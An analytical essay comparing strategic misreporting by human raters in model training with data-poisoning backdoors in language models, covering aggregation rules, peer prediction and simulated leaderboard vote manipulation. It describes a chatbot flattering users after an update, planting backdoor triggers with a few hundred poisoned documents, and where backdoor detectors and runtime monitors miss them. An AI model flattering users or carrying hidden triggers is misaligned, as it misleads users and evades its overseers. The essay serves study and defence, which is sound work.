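
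Answer A is clear, with features of about (0.99, 0, 0). Answer B mentions the author briefly and is full of semicolons, with features of about (0, 0.1, 0.995). If everyone is honest, A wins by 0.99 to 0.1. But if the last rater claims to care only about semicolons, as strongly as the rules allow, B appears to be worth 0.995 and wins, so the real total falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

The semicolons resemble a backdoor trigger in that nobody else has a reason to report a preference about them, so no data opposes the false reports on that feature. But a trigger appears in the prompt and doesn't affect answers to prompts without it, whereas everyone who uses this model has to read the semicolons. The liar also benefits only because the semicolons appear in the same answer as the author. To copy this trick, a rater would have to find a feature that other people ignore and that usually accompanies what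 the rater wants.

The comparison fails more seriously because a few honest raters with strong preferences could defeat the lie, whereas adding more clean text of the usual kind didn't protect the model in the backdoor experiments. Every honest rater in the proof prefers A to B, so there is plenty of data favoring A. They lose because each cares so little that their weights add up to 1, the most that the liar can report alone. The proof works for any number of raters only because each honest rater's weight shrinks as their number grows. If just two of them had weights of 1 for clarity, those two alone would give A a score of 1.98 and the lie would fail.

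In this example, a liar can outweigh other people until their combined preferences exceed the maximum report, which takes about 100 people with weights of 0.01 but only five with weights of 0.2. The same is roughly true if the developer pools votes instead of estimating each person's weights. Suppose each of the 100 raters compares A with B 1,000 times. If the honest raters' scores for A and B differ by 0.01, each picks A about 50.25% of the time, which gives A a total lead of about 495 votes. The liar can overturn that lead with 1,000 votes for B. If the scores differed by 0.2, eleven honest raters could outvote the liar.

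The size of the damage also depends on how we measure it. Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as the average of the raters' utilities, but in this proof they use the sum. In the example, the lie lowers the average from about 0.0098 to 0.001, which destroys about 90% of the available welfare. But the absolute loss per person is tiny, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows.

Lying raises the rater's utility only from 0 to 0.1, and the gain in the proof has to shrink for the damage to grow. If the gain were 0.01, the lie would destroy about 99% of the total welfare, but a gain that small may not make lying worth the trouble, except to a saboteur, who needs no personal gain.

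### The price of a strategyproof rule

If raters can gain by lying under existing methods, a developer might look for a strategyproof rule, under which they can't. But Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that for every such rule, there are preferences for which it achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections. If a voting rule can produce at least three different winners and never rewards lying, it must be a dictatorship that always elects one particular voter's favourite. To apply this to training, the researchers treat each possible answer as a candidate. Each rater gives their favourite answer a score of 1, their second choice almost 1 and the rest almost 0.

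Suppose a rule for ten raters always picks rater 1's favourite answer. If the other nine place no value on that answer, and their own favourite is rater 1's second choice, the rule achieves a total utility of about 1 when almost 10 was possible. A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers is also strategyproof, but it does badly when nobody likes either answer.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, which the others don't value, and they all have the same second choice. The shared second choice would give each rater almost 1, for a total of almost 10. A random dictator would pick their own favourite, for a total of about 1.

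With thousands of raters, a guarantee of 1/k is close to zero. But this is the worst case, and it assumes that raters' preferences can be any ranking of the answers. A rule can do much better if preferences or the available behaviours have a more convenient structure.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule for one such structure. It estimates each rater's weights from only that rater's votes, then takes the median estimate for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the rule uses a range of plausible values for each rater and selects the model that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

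Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. Suppose five raters give bluntness weights of −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.18 and the median is 0.2. If the rater who most wants bluntness reports 50 instead of 0.5, the average jumps to about 10, but the median stays at 0.2. That rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.2, which would lower it when they want it higher. The semicolon trick also fails with a median, because all the other raters give semicolons a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever the liar reports.

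The guarantee holds only if the model can adjust every feature independently, within fixed limits. The best model then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. In effect, raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature, so nobody can make the model blunter by lying about how much they value warmth.

This is a strong assumption. In the example with two raters, it would allow an answer with features (3/4, 1/2), which is as blunt as B and as warm as A. Both raters would get everything they wanted, so neither would have a reason to lie. Real answers often involve trade-offs, since more detail usually makes an answer longer and blunt criticism is rarely as warm as gentle criticism.

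Even with independent features, the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change which side of zero a median falls on. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that a rater can gain by lying is

κ × √(d / n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater judges. The factor κ is small when those comparisons cover all the ways in which the model could behave, and large when they leave some of them out. Halving the limit takes four times as many votes from each person. With 15 features, √(d / n) is about 0.04 for a rater with 10,000 votes, but about 1.2 for one with ten. The guarantee therefore says little about casual users. It also assumes that raters can't affect κ, which is reasonable when the developer picks the comparisons but not when users write the prompts.

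The rule's shortfall in welfare has a limit too. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√(d / k) + k × κ* × √(d / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first part shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows. To keep the second part steady while going from 10 raters to 100, each rater would have to supply 100 times as many votes. That might suit a small panel of paid annotators, but a chatbot has the opposite pattern, with a very large number of users who each vote a few times.

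The first part may not shrink either. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as raters are added, which is true when preferences are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided. If 40% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 60% give it −0.1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The rule then provides as little of the feature as possible, however many people take part, even though providing as much as possible would produce higher total welfare. A large minority with a strong need loses to a majority with a slight dislike, as the low-income students did.

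### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from the finished model's effects on people instead of its weights. They use the same kind of linear preferences and describe a model by its impact, a list of numbers for how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

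They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. The other people's reports determine which impacts are on your menu, and the rule gives you the one your report ranks highest. Since your report can't add anything to the menu, you can't gain by misreporting. In the two-rater example, by contrast, rater 1's false report made answer B available when an honest one would not have.

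One family of strategyproof rules settles each choice between two answers by a separate vote. The result depends only on which answer each person prefers, and an extra vote for an answer must never make the model less likely to choose it. Majority voting qualifies, and so does picking a random person for each question and answering as they would. A developer can build a single model that reproduces the average effect of this random selection, or comes arbitrarily close to it. Like the median rule, these rules prevent people from gaining on one issue by lying about another.

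Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that even the random version can fall short of the best total welfare by any amount. The worst cases again involve a small group with a very strong preference and a large majority with a weak opposing one. In their calculations from people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, it lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, because that pattern didn't arise. For the choices about chatbot answers, which 2,387 annotators made, it still left some people worse off than a model that chose at random.

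These results assume that a fixed list of features captures everything people care about, and that the developer knows roughly which questions the model will face. The developer must also set each person's share of the vote in advance. If people can increase their share by rating more answers, the proof no longer holds against someone who does so.

### Rewarding accuracy

Some systems try to reward honesty by giving accurate raters more influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a navigation app whose users report how likely it is that a road is congested. The app later checks these reports against road sensors and adjusts each user's weight accordingly.

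A poorly designed scheme for weighting users by accuracy encourages exaggeration. Suppose users report the probability of congestion, and the truth is scored as 1 for congested and 0 for clear. A user gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if they report 0.6, but 0.6 if they report 0.8. If the scheme instead estimates reliability from agreement with other users, people can gain influence by copying the majority.

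Hao and Duan's solution is to multiply each user's weight by

1 − α × (report − truth)²

after every round, where α is a small constant and the squared error is averaged over the round's questions. If a user believes the probability is q and reports x, their expected squared error is (x − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when x equals q. Honesty therefore gives them the highest expected weight. Over time, the app also does almost as well as if it had followed the most accurate user from the start. A median doesn't achieve this even when everyone is honest, because it never gives the best-informed user full control.

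Hao and Duan's method solves a different problem from the strategic rater's. Their users want influence or pay for its own sake and have no stake in what the model says. The method also needs a fact to check reports against. It could help with false claims about a stock market crash, but not with misreported preferences about how blunt a chatbot should be, because there is no observable fact to check them against.

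Payments can sometimes encourage honesty about matters of taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, a group of older methods that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answer directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A payment would also have to be worth more to the rater than the change they could get by lying, so the people with the most to gain from changing a shared model would need the largest payments to stay honest.

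## How far people misreport, alone and together

A rating is strategic if the person would have given a different one had they believed their rating wouldn't affect the model. Someone who prefers gentle answers and says so, against the majority, disagrees sincerely. A bored annotator who clicks at random is careless. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise of their own poem likes the answer, so the rating is honest even if it teaches the model to flatter. These can all look the same in a log of clicks. To identify strategic ratings, researchers have to change what people believe about the consequences of their ratings, or assign people preferences and see what they report.

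People can also mislead an algorithm on impulse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of somebody who wants calm music while working but keeps listening to a favourite, distracting singer, so the algorithm learns to play more of that singer. In the model, the listener can correct this only by rejecting songs they would enjoy now, which is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. In this case, a strategic listener gives the algorithm more accurate information about what they want than a naive one does.

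The most relevant measurements of strategic behaviour come from a music player, votes on budgets and experiments on lying. None of them involves people rating a chatbot.

### Training one's own feed

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The songs were random throughout, so the groups differed only in their beliefs.

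Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations added about 3.6 ratings. Carelessness was less common, with about 7% of participants without technical problems failing at least two attention checks.

People evidently adjust their feedback to what they think an algorithm does with it. But extra ratings aren't necessarily false, and there was no way to tell from the experiment whether any particular like was sincere. The clearest signs of misreporting come from the survey afterwards, in which nearly half of the participants said they try to steer their recommendations on real platforms. Some said they ignore things they enjoy to avoid being shown too many of them.

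These people were shaping their own feeds, where one person's clicks can have a visible effect. A rater of a shared model has less to gain personally, and in that respect is more like the participants who expected no recommendations and gave less feedback. But those participants also responded when told that likes mattered, and Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that this information had a larger effect on people who expected a reward. Some of the response may therefore come from a wish to be understood rather than a calculation about future benefits.

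### Averages and medians in practice

In theory, people have a reason to exaggerate their requests when a rule averages them, but little reason when it takes the median. It is less clear how much people exaggerate in practice. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, note that theoretical models of voting by average make conflicting predictions about how much people will slant their votes.

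In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) tested the two rules with real money. They invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the average of the votes and half used the median. Only 140 students voted, or four to five per group.

The votes were no more extreme under the average than under the median. Afterwards, 5 of the 74 people who voted under the average said they hadn't voted for the split they really wanted, as did 6 of the 66 under the median. A sample this small could miss a modest difference, and some people may not have admitted to voting strategically. But almost any voter who disagreed with the expected result could have gained by voting for an extreme split, and few seem to have tried.

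Feeling powerless doesn't explain these voters' honesty. When the result was the average of the votes, a single vote changed it by €4.48 on average, far more influence than one rater has over a large model. By the researchers' rough classification, 81% of these voters overestimated their effect. So people may be honest even when they believe their vote matters. The overestimates also suggest that limiting influence won't necessarily discourage misreporting by raters who don't realise how small their influence is.

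The same two researchers got nearly the opposite result in a laboratory. For *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 students, in groups of five, divide a budget between three projects. They assigned each student an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. The median votes for the three projects may not add up to the whole budget, so the researchers scaled them to fit, which occasionally lets a student earn more with a well-chosen lie.

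Across 2,880 decisions, students voted honestly, for their assigned ideal, 6% of the time under the average and 19% under the scaled median. They became less honest with experience. When they didn't know one another's ideals, honest votes under the average fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Students' average payoff per round was about 18% higher under the scaled median, even though the researchers had chosen cases in which the two rules should give the same result if everyone played the most obvious strategies.

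Most votes under the median rule were also false, although the students would usually have done just as well by voting honestly. Some said they were trying to irritate the others. So removing the reward for lying doesn't guarantee honest data.

The laboratory students had money at stake, a known target and a result after every round, which let them learn what worked. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has none of these. They see no change after one vote, and if the model changes months later, they can't tell whether their ratings contributed. So most casual raters probably don't learn to exaggerate by trial and error, though they could still learn it from other people or work it out for themselves.

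### Lying when nobody can check

In a common experiment on lying, a person rolls a die in private and reports the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but researchers can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this held when the stakes were much higher. Further experiments suggested that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

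*The truth about lies*, another meta-analysis, covers 565 experiments and reports that dishonesty does depend on the size of the reward, as well as on how the lie affects others. It also reports more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. The two budget experiments fit this pattern, although they also differed in payment and repetition.

If people turn down certain, immediate money to stay honest, a slight dislike of lying should outweigh the tiny benefit of one false rating. But a die roll has a true answer, whereas someone who presses thumbs-down on a passable answer because they want a blunter model may not feel that they have lied. A single thumbs-down also doesn't look suspicious, so the wish to be seen as honest gives people little reason to rate truthfully. The students in the laboratory budget experiment probably saw their votes as moves in a game, which would explain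 why they were so much less honest than people reporting die rolls. How a developer words the request could therefore matter. A developer who asks "Which answer do you prefer?" is requesting a truthful report, while one who says "Help shape the next model" is inviting people to think about the result.

### When everyone exaggerates a little

Misreporting can do harm even if each person has almost no influence. Suppose a developer asks everyone to rate a proposed change to the model from −1 to +1, and makes the change if the average is above zero. Of the users, 60% value the change at +0.2 and 40% at −0.8. If they are honest, the average is

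0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.20,

and the developer leaves the model alone. If everyone instead reports the end of the scale on their side, the average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.20,

and the change goes ahead. The majority gains a little, the minority loses a lot, and people are worse off by 0.20 on average.

Users can distort the average without coordinating. Among 1,000 users, one mild supporter who exaggerates from 0.2 to 1 raises the average by only 0.0008. But when everyone exaggerates, each mild supporter shifts the average more than each strong opponent, who can only move from −0.8 to −1. If everyone reports an extreme, the developer can still tell which side each person is on, but not how much they care.

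The outcome depends on how common exaggeration is. If a share f of each group exaggerates, the average report is

−0.20 + 0.40 × f,

so the decision flips once more than half of the users do it. If 7% exaggerated, about the share of voters who admitted to misreporting under the average in the field experiment, the average would be −0.17 and the decision would stand. If 94% did, matching the share of false votes under the average in the laboratory, it would be about +0.18. (Many of the laboratory votes were false without being extreme, so this overstates their effect.)

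The same thing can happen when raters choose between two answers. If the values above are gaps between scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, honest supporters pick the changed style about 55% of the time and honest opponents 31%, so it gets about 45% of all votes and loses. If everybody always picks their favourite, it gets 60% and wins.

Switching to a median wouldn't help here, because a median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. The median of the honest reports is +0.2, so the developer would make the harmful change even if nobody exaggerated.

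Backdoor experiments can't show this kind of harm. They compare a model trained on clean data with one trained on the same data plus a small amount of poison, and then look for the planted behaviour. In the example above, there is no small set of bad data to remove, because most of the reports are false and no single one matters. A model trained on them would show no strange behaviour, only a style that most people mildly like. To detect the harm, a researcher would need to know how much each person really cared. Researchers could measure such a loss in the laboratory budget experiment because they had assigned the preferences themselves.

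### Many accounts, campaigns and shared interests

A group of attackers can divide up the work of planting a backdoor. If 250 documents are enough, 250 people can write one each, provided they all use the same trigger. People who merely share an interest couldn't do this by accident, because they would have no way to settle on the same secret phrase. Without talking, they can agree only on something everyone can see, such as wanting blunter answers, and other people will want the opposite. The backdoor results therefore apply more to groups that plan together than to crowds with similar tastes.

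One person with many accounts doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, but they still have to cast every vote. If the effect of one extra vote isn't worth the effort to them, a thousand extra votes aren't worth it either. More accounts help if software casts the votes with little effort, or if the result changes only when many extra votes together cross a threshold.

In a campaign, each vote benefits every member who wants the same change. Suppose there are 1,000 members, and an extra vote benefits each of them by a hundredth of the effort it takes to cast. Nobody would cast it for their own benefit alone, but its total benefit to the group is ten times the effort. A campaign can therefore motivate people who wouldn't bother alone, if they care about the other members. Those who don't care will be tempted to leave the voting to others.

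Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some people do this in organised movements, for example to promote books by marginalised authors whose work they believe an algorithm suppresses.

A campaign of false ratings can improve a recommender. Fedorova and colleagues modelled one that can learn only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings. It learns mainstream taste and recommends popular items to everyone, including a minority who would prefer something else. If enough mainstream users overrate a niche item, the system can learn the minority's taste too and serve them better. The exaggeration has to be large enough to have an effect, but if it is too large, the system wrongly treats the campaigners as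 members of the minority.

They also simulated a campaign using records from the book site Goodreads. They added niche titles to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, then trained a small language model on the records to recommend books. Readers of niche books got much better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This shows that false ratings can make up for a system's failure to learn what a minority wants, but the collective was very large, so it doesn't suggest that a few hundred people could do the same.

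Other campaigns set out to make a system worse. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) propose that the public could put pressure on technology companies by withholding data, poisoning it or giving it to competitors. The protesters might be concerned about privacy or working conditions, so they may have no complaint about the model's answers. Like saboteurs, they are willing to damage the model, but they would have a reason to stop if the company gave in.

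Vincent and colleagues think people could take part without much central organisation, as they do in hashtag campaigns. They cite a survey in which 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of some technology in protest, a much milder step than poisoning. Withholding data requires no lie but can still change a shared model. If 70 raters prefer gentle answers and 30 prefer blunt ones, a boycott by 40 of the gentle side produces a tie, which gives more influence to the raters they disagree with.

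### Votes on a leaderboard

Companies have a strong motive to organise votes on public leaderboards for language models, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated manipulation using about 100,000 real votes on 55 models from the site LMArena.

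Their simplest attacker votes for a chosen model whenever it appears, and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models shown, to pull down the chosen model's rivals. With up to 10,000 added votes, about 10% of the total, this raised models by as many as 15 places. A slower method that recalculated the scores before each vote raised them by up to 20. Moving up two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2%.

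The attacker has to work out which models wrote the answers. Fleisig and colleagues could identify open models with over 80% precision by checking which model would have been most likely to write that exact text. For models that companies keep private, precision was around 40% to 50%, still better than chance.

Supporters of a model that is unusually good at one language can also attack the ranking without casting false votes. They write all their prompts in that language and honestly pick the better answer, so their choice of questions distorts the ranking. Users can cause a similar distortion when they rate only the subjects they care about.

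These are simulations, so they show that a leaderboard is vulnerable, not that anyone has cheated. They also make manipulating a ranking look easier than changing a model's behaviour, because models with similar scores can swap places after a very small change. But they give a realistic idea of the effort involved. At 50 votes a day, one person would need 40 days to cast 2,000 votes, while a team of 40 could do it in a day. An ordinary user who prefers blunt answers is unlikely to make that effort, but a company whose income depends on the result might.

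### Sincere ratings that all lean the same way

A new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to GPT-4o flattering its users after OpenAI's April 2025 update. Users didn't need to lie for this to happen. If many people like being praised and rate praise highly, their honest ratings push a model towards it just as a campaign of false ratings would.

In existing data, the push toward agreeing with the user seems fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 1.5 points in Community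 Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Even so, training can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency. In the first two datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, excluding comparisons in which both answers were equally agreeable. A model that matched this proportion would agree only slightly too often. A model trained to give whichever kind of answer scores higher would choose the agreeable one nearly every time, unless other training signals counteracted this. OpenAI's update had apparently weakened the signal that had been limiting this tendency.

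Flattery has causes other than ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

A person who rewards flattery may also not want others to be flattered. They might enjoy hearing that their own business plan is brilliant, yet want the same model to be frank with their business partner. Their rating is an honest report of how they felt about one answer, but a shared model trained on it applies what it learned to everyone.

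Developers may be able to reduce the problem partly by changing whom they ask and how. When users made false claims about moral questions or their dealings with other people, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The examples and instructions also differed, so differences between the two groups of people may not explain the whole gap.

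## What an operator can detect

Backdoors and dishonest ratings are hard to detect for different reasons. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone types the trigger, so the models in the backdoor studies remained highly accurate on inputs without it. A strategic rater's effect is visible, because anyone who uses the model can notice that its answers have become blunter. But nobody else can see what the rater really prefers, so a false rating looks the same as a sincere minority opinion.

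### Before training

Anyone who read one of the gibberish documents would notice something odd about it, but the developer would have to find 250 of them among the roughly 150 million documents of similar length that would make up the largest training set in that study. An automatic filter that discards very improbable text would probably catch most of them, though it might miss the passages that switched to fluent German. If the filter also wrongly discarded 1% of honest web pages, the developer would lose little, because other pages usually contain similar material.

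A single misreported rating looks normal. An operator can learn more from a rater's whole record, since someone who picks the blunt answer 95 times in 100 will stand out if most people pick it 40 times. But a person who honestly and strongly prefers blunt answers would have the same record.

Existing filters for careless annotators could remove honest ones with minority opinions instead. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common methods of finding spammers (people who label without doing the task) on subjective questions. These methods look for unusual labelling, but most spammers' labels were distributed much like those of good annotators, and spammers often labelled less randomly than honest annotators did.

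Strategic raters are probably rare, which makes them harder to detect. All the numbers in this table are assumed, including the operator's 10,000 raters, and the operator uses a filter that flags unusual records.

| Raters | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Honest, with a minority taste | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Other honest raters | 8,900 | 1% | 89 |

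The filter catches most of the strategic raters, but they make up only 14% of the 569 people it flags. About 70% of those flagged are honest people with a minority taste. If the operator removes everyone flagged, the honest minority shrinks from 10% of the raters to about 6%. Even if the filter flagged only 20% of that minority, strategic raters would be just 22% of the people flagged.

### After training

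Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was more successful in their programme's tests but takes far more computation. They concluded that large language models accept too many possible inputs for traditional methods to be practical.

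Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by getting the model to reveal training data. They prompted each model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, which often made it reproduce text from its fine-tuning, including poisoned examples. Their scanner collected strings that recurred in this text, added each one to ordinary questions, and looked for signs of a trigger, such as answers that became much more predictable. It flagged 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, five of six that had learned to write insecure code, and none of 13 clean models.

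Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how false alarms can go unnoticed. Its test of a model's weights flagged every backdoor in the study, but also two of six clean models in a run that included some trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed those false alarms.

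The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a similar sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the franchise.

Other methods need no access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new prompts. Across six backdoored models, 2.16% of rounds exposed a trigger, while 0.17% of rounds on clean models gave false alarms. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds would expose a trigger in an average backdoored model about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. But the average is misleading, because the method exposed no trigger in one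 of the six backdoored models.

An operator who finds a possible trigger can test it by typing it in and seeing whether the model starts writing insecure code, so a false alarm wastes only some time. An operator who suspects a rater of misreporting strategically has no equivalent test, because no prompt to the model reveals what a person sincerely wants.

An operator also can't easily measure what one rater's lies did to the model. In the earlier example of a rater with 100 of 10,000 votes, exaggeration raised the preferred answer's share from 50.2% to 50.5%. Even if the operator had a second model trained on the rater's honest votes, they would need more than 200,000 answers from each model to distinguish that difference reliably from chance. An effect this small also does little harm, whereas a backdoor can have a drastic effect and still go unnoticed.

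### While people use the model

An operator can also watch for a backdoor while people use the model. *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on a common way of speeding up chatbots, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, the large model's output differs more from what the small model predicts, so the large model rejects more of the drafts. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of prompts with a trigger produced acceptance rates in the normal range. Most false alarms came from short, harmless replies. The method can fail if the small model has learned the same backdoor.

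A defence can raise many false alarms in a popular product. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a defence for models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. The defence wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of ordinary prompts to clean models. At those rates, a product that receives a million prompts a day would have more than 50,000 false alarms daily.

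These monitors look for sudden departures from a model's usual behaviour, so they would probably miss a model that had become slightly blunter in all its answers. Simpler measures, such as tracking the average bluntness of answers or reading complaints, would work better. But an operator can't tell from complaints about an answer whether dishonest ratings, sincere ratings or a change in the training method caused it.

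### Repeated questions and known answers

Companies that pay annotators can test them directly. One method is to show a person the same pair of answers twice and see whether they make the same choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and picks at random for the rest. If careful judgements sometimes change too, at a rate set by δ, the chance of two matching choices is

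1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2.

When δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95% of the time and one who always guesses matches 50%. An expert could check the ratings instead, but people with different tastes can reasonably disagree. For three of the four datasets in the study, separating careful annotators from less careful ones with reasonable confidence would take 100 to 500 inspected ratings per person, even under ideal conditions.

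Asking the same question twice can't expose a rater who lies consistently, and it may even favour the liar. Suppose a rater with a mild preference would honestly pick the blunt answer 62% of the time. If each choice is independent, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their two choices match with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%. If they exaggerate and pick the blunt answer 95% of the time, the choices match about 90% of the time. The exaggerator therefore looks careful, while the honest rater looks as if they are guessing. Honest raters who remember their first choice would match more often than this.

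Real annotators are often inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at cases where the same person rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

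In the second dataset, the more inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing those with high inconsistency reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The researchers don't know whether removing them would produce a better model. They also note that consistency checks can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. For the same reason, the checks would miss someone who lies consistently.

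Known-answer questions have a similar weakness. The company hides some questions with clear answers among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to people who get enough of them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. In their experiments with paid workers, such questions revealed people's behaviour better than standard attention checks. But a question with one certain answer can't test a matter of taste. Someone who wants blunter answers can correctly reject a nonsensical reply, collect the bonus and still exaggerate that preference on the ordinary questions.

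Questions with known answers work less well even as a test of effort when annotators can copy an AI's suggestions. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if annotators earn a fixed amount per correct answer, the pay needed to keep them checking the AI grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They propose inserting deliberately wrong suggestions and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that checking stays worthwhile however accurate the AI becomes. This again rewards attention, and a strategic rater may be very attentive.

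### Paying people to predict one another

Peer prediction doesn't require a known answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the standard version, which pays people according to how well their report predicts the report of another, randomly chosen person. Suppose people who like an answer expect 70% of others to like it, and people who dislike it expect 40% of others to like it. The operator treats a report of "like" as a forecast of 0.7 and a report of "dislike" as a forecast of 0.4, and pays

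1 − (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the other person reports "like" and 0 if they report "dislike". The table shows a rater's expected payment if everyone else is honest.

| The rater's real opinion and expectation | Reports "like" | Reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes it, expects 70% of others to like it | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Dislikes it, expects 40% of others to like it | 0.67 | 0.76 |
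| Has either opinion, expects 60% of others to like it | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Raters earn the most by reporting honestly in the first two rows. In the last row, the rater's own opinion doesn't affect what they expect from others, so they earn the most by reporting "like" whatever they think. This could easily be true of people who know their taste is unusual.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls it unrealistic to assume that everyone starts from the same beliefs. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make this assumption unnecessary. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) covers opinions as well as measurements, but it guarantees honest reports only if people's beliefs are all close to a publicly known distribution of answers.

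People can also earn more if they all stop reporting honestly. If everyone in the example always reports "like", each person receives 0.91, more than any honest rater can expect, and the operator learns nothing. A coordinated campaign could exploit this. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) warns that checking people only against their peers is vulnerable to collusion, and its own guarantee holds only while the share of adversaries stays below a limit. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of these schemes, keeping people honest takes fewer checks against the truth if the operator relies on those checks alone. This helps when people report facts, but not when they report their tastes.

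Whether honesty is a person's best strategy also depends on how they are paid. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), Zhang, Pennock and colleagues note that schemes usually guarantee only that honesty maximizes a person's average score, but real payments often don't rise in step with the score. For example, a person may get a bonus for passing a threshold. They found that no existing scheme naturally keeps honesty optimal under such payments without strong assumptions.

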